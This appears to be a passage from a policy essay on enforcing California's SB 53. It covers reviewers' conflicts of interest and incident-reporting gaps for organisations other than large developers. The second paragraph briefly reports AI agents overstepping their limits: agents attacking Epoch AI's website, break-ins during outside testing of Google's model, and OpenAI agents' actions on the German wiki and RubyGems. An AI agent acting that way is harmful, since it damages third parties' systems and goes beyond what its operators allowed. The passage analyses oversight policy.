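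Expertise is scarce, so the same people move between writing the rules and working for the companies that must follow them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on enforcing SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives reports under the law, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. The paper discloses these moves, and they don't make its advice wrong, but they do mean that California needs some reviewers with no prospect of working for the companies.

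Rules aimed at large developers can miss incidents that begin elsewhere. Google's break-ins happened while an outside laboratory was testing its model, according to Fischer and Presta, and Trajectory Labs, whose agents attacked Epoch AI's website, is a model-testing business. A law that binds only developers may not cover the organisation with the best records. CSET proposes adding voluntary reports and a channel for the public. California already lets members of the public report critical incidents, but its emergency office must review only developers' reports and is free to ignore the rest, even though outsiders uncovered what OpenAI's agents had done on the German wiki and RubyGems.
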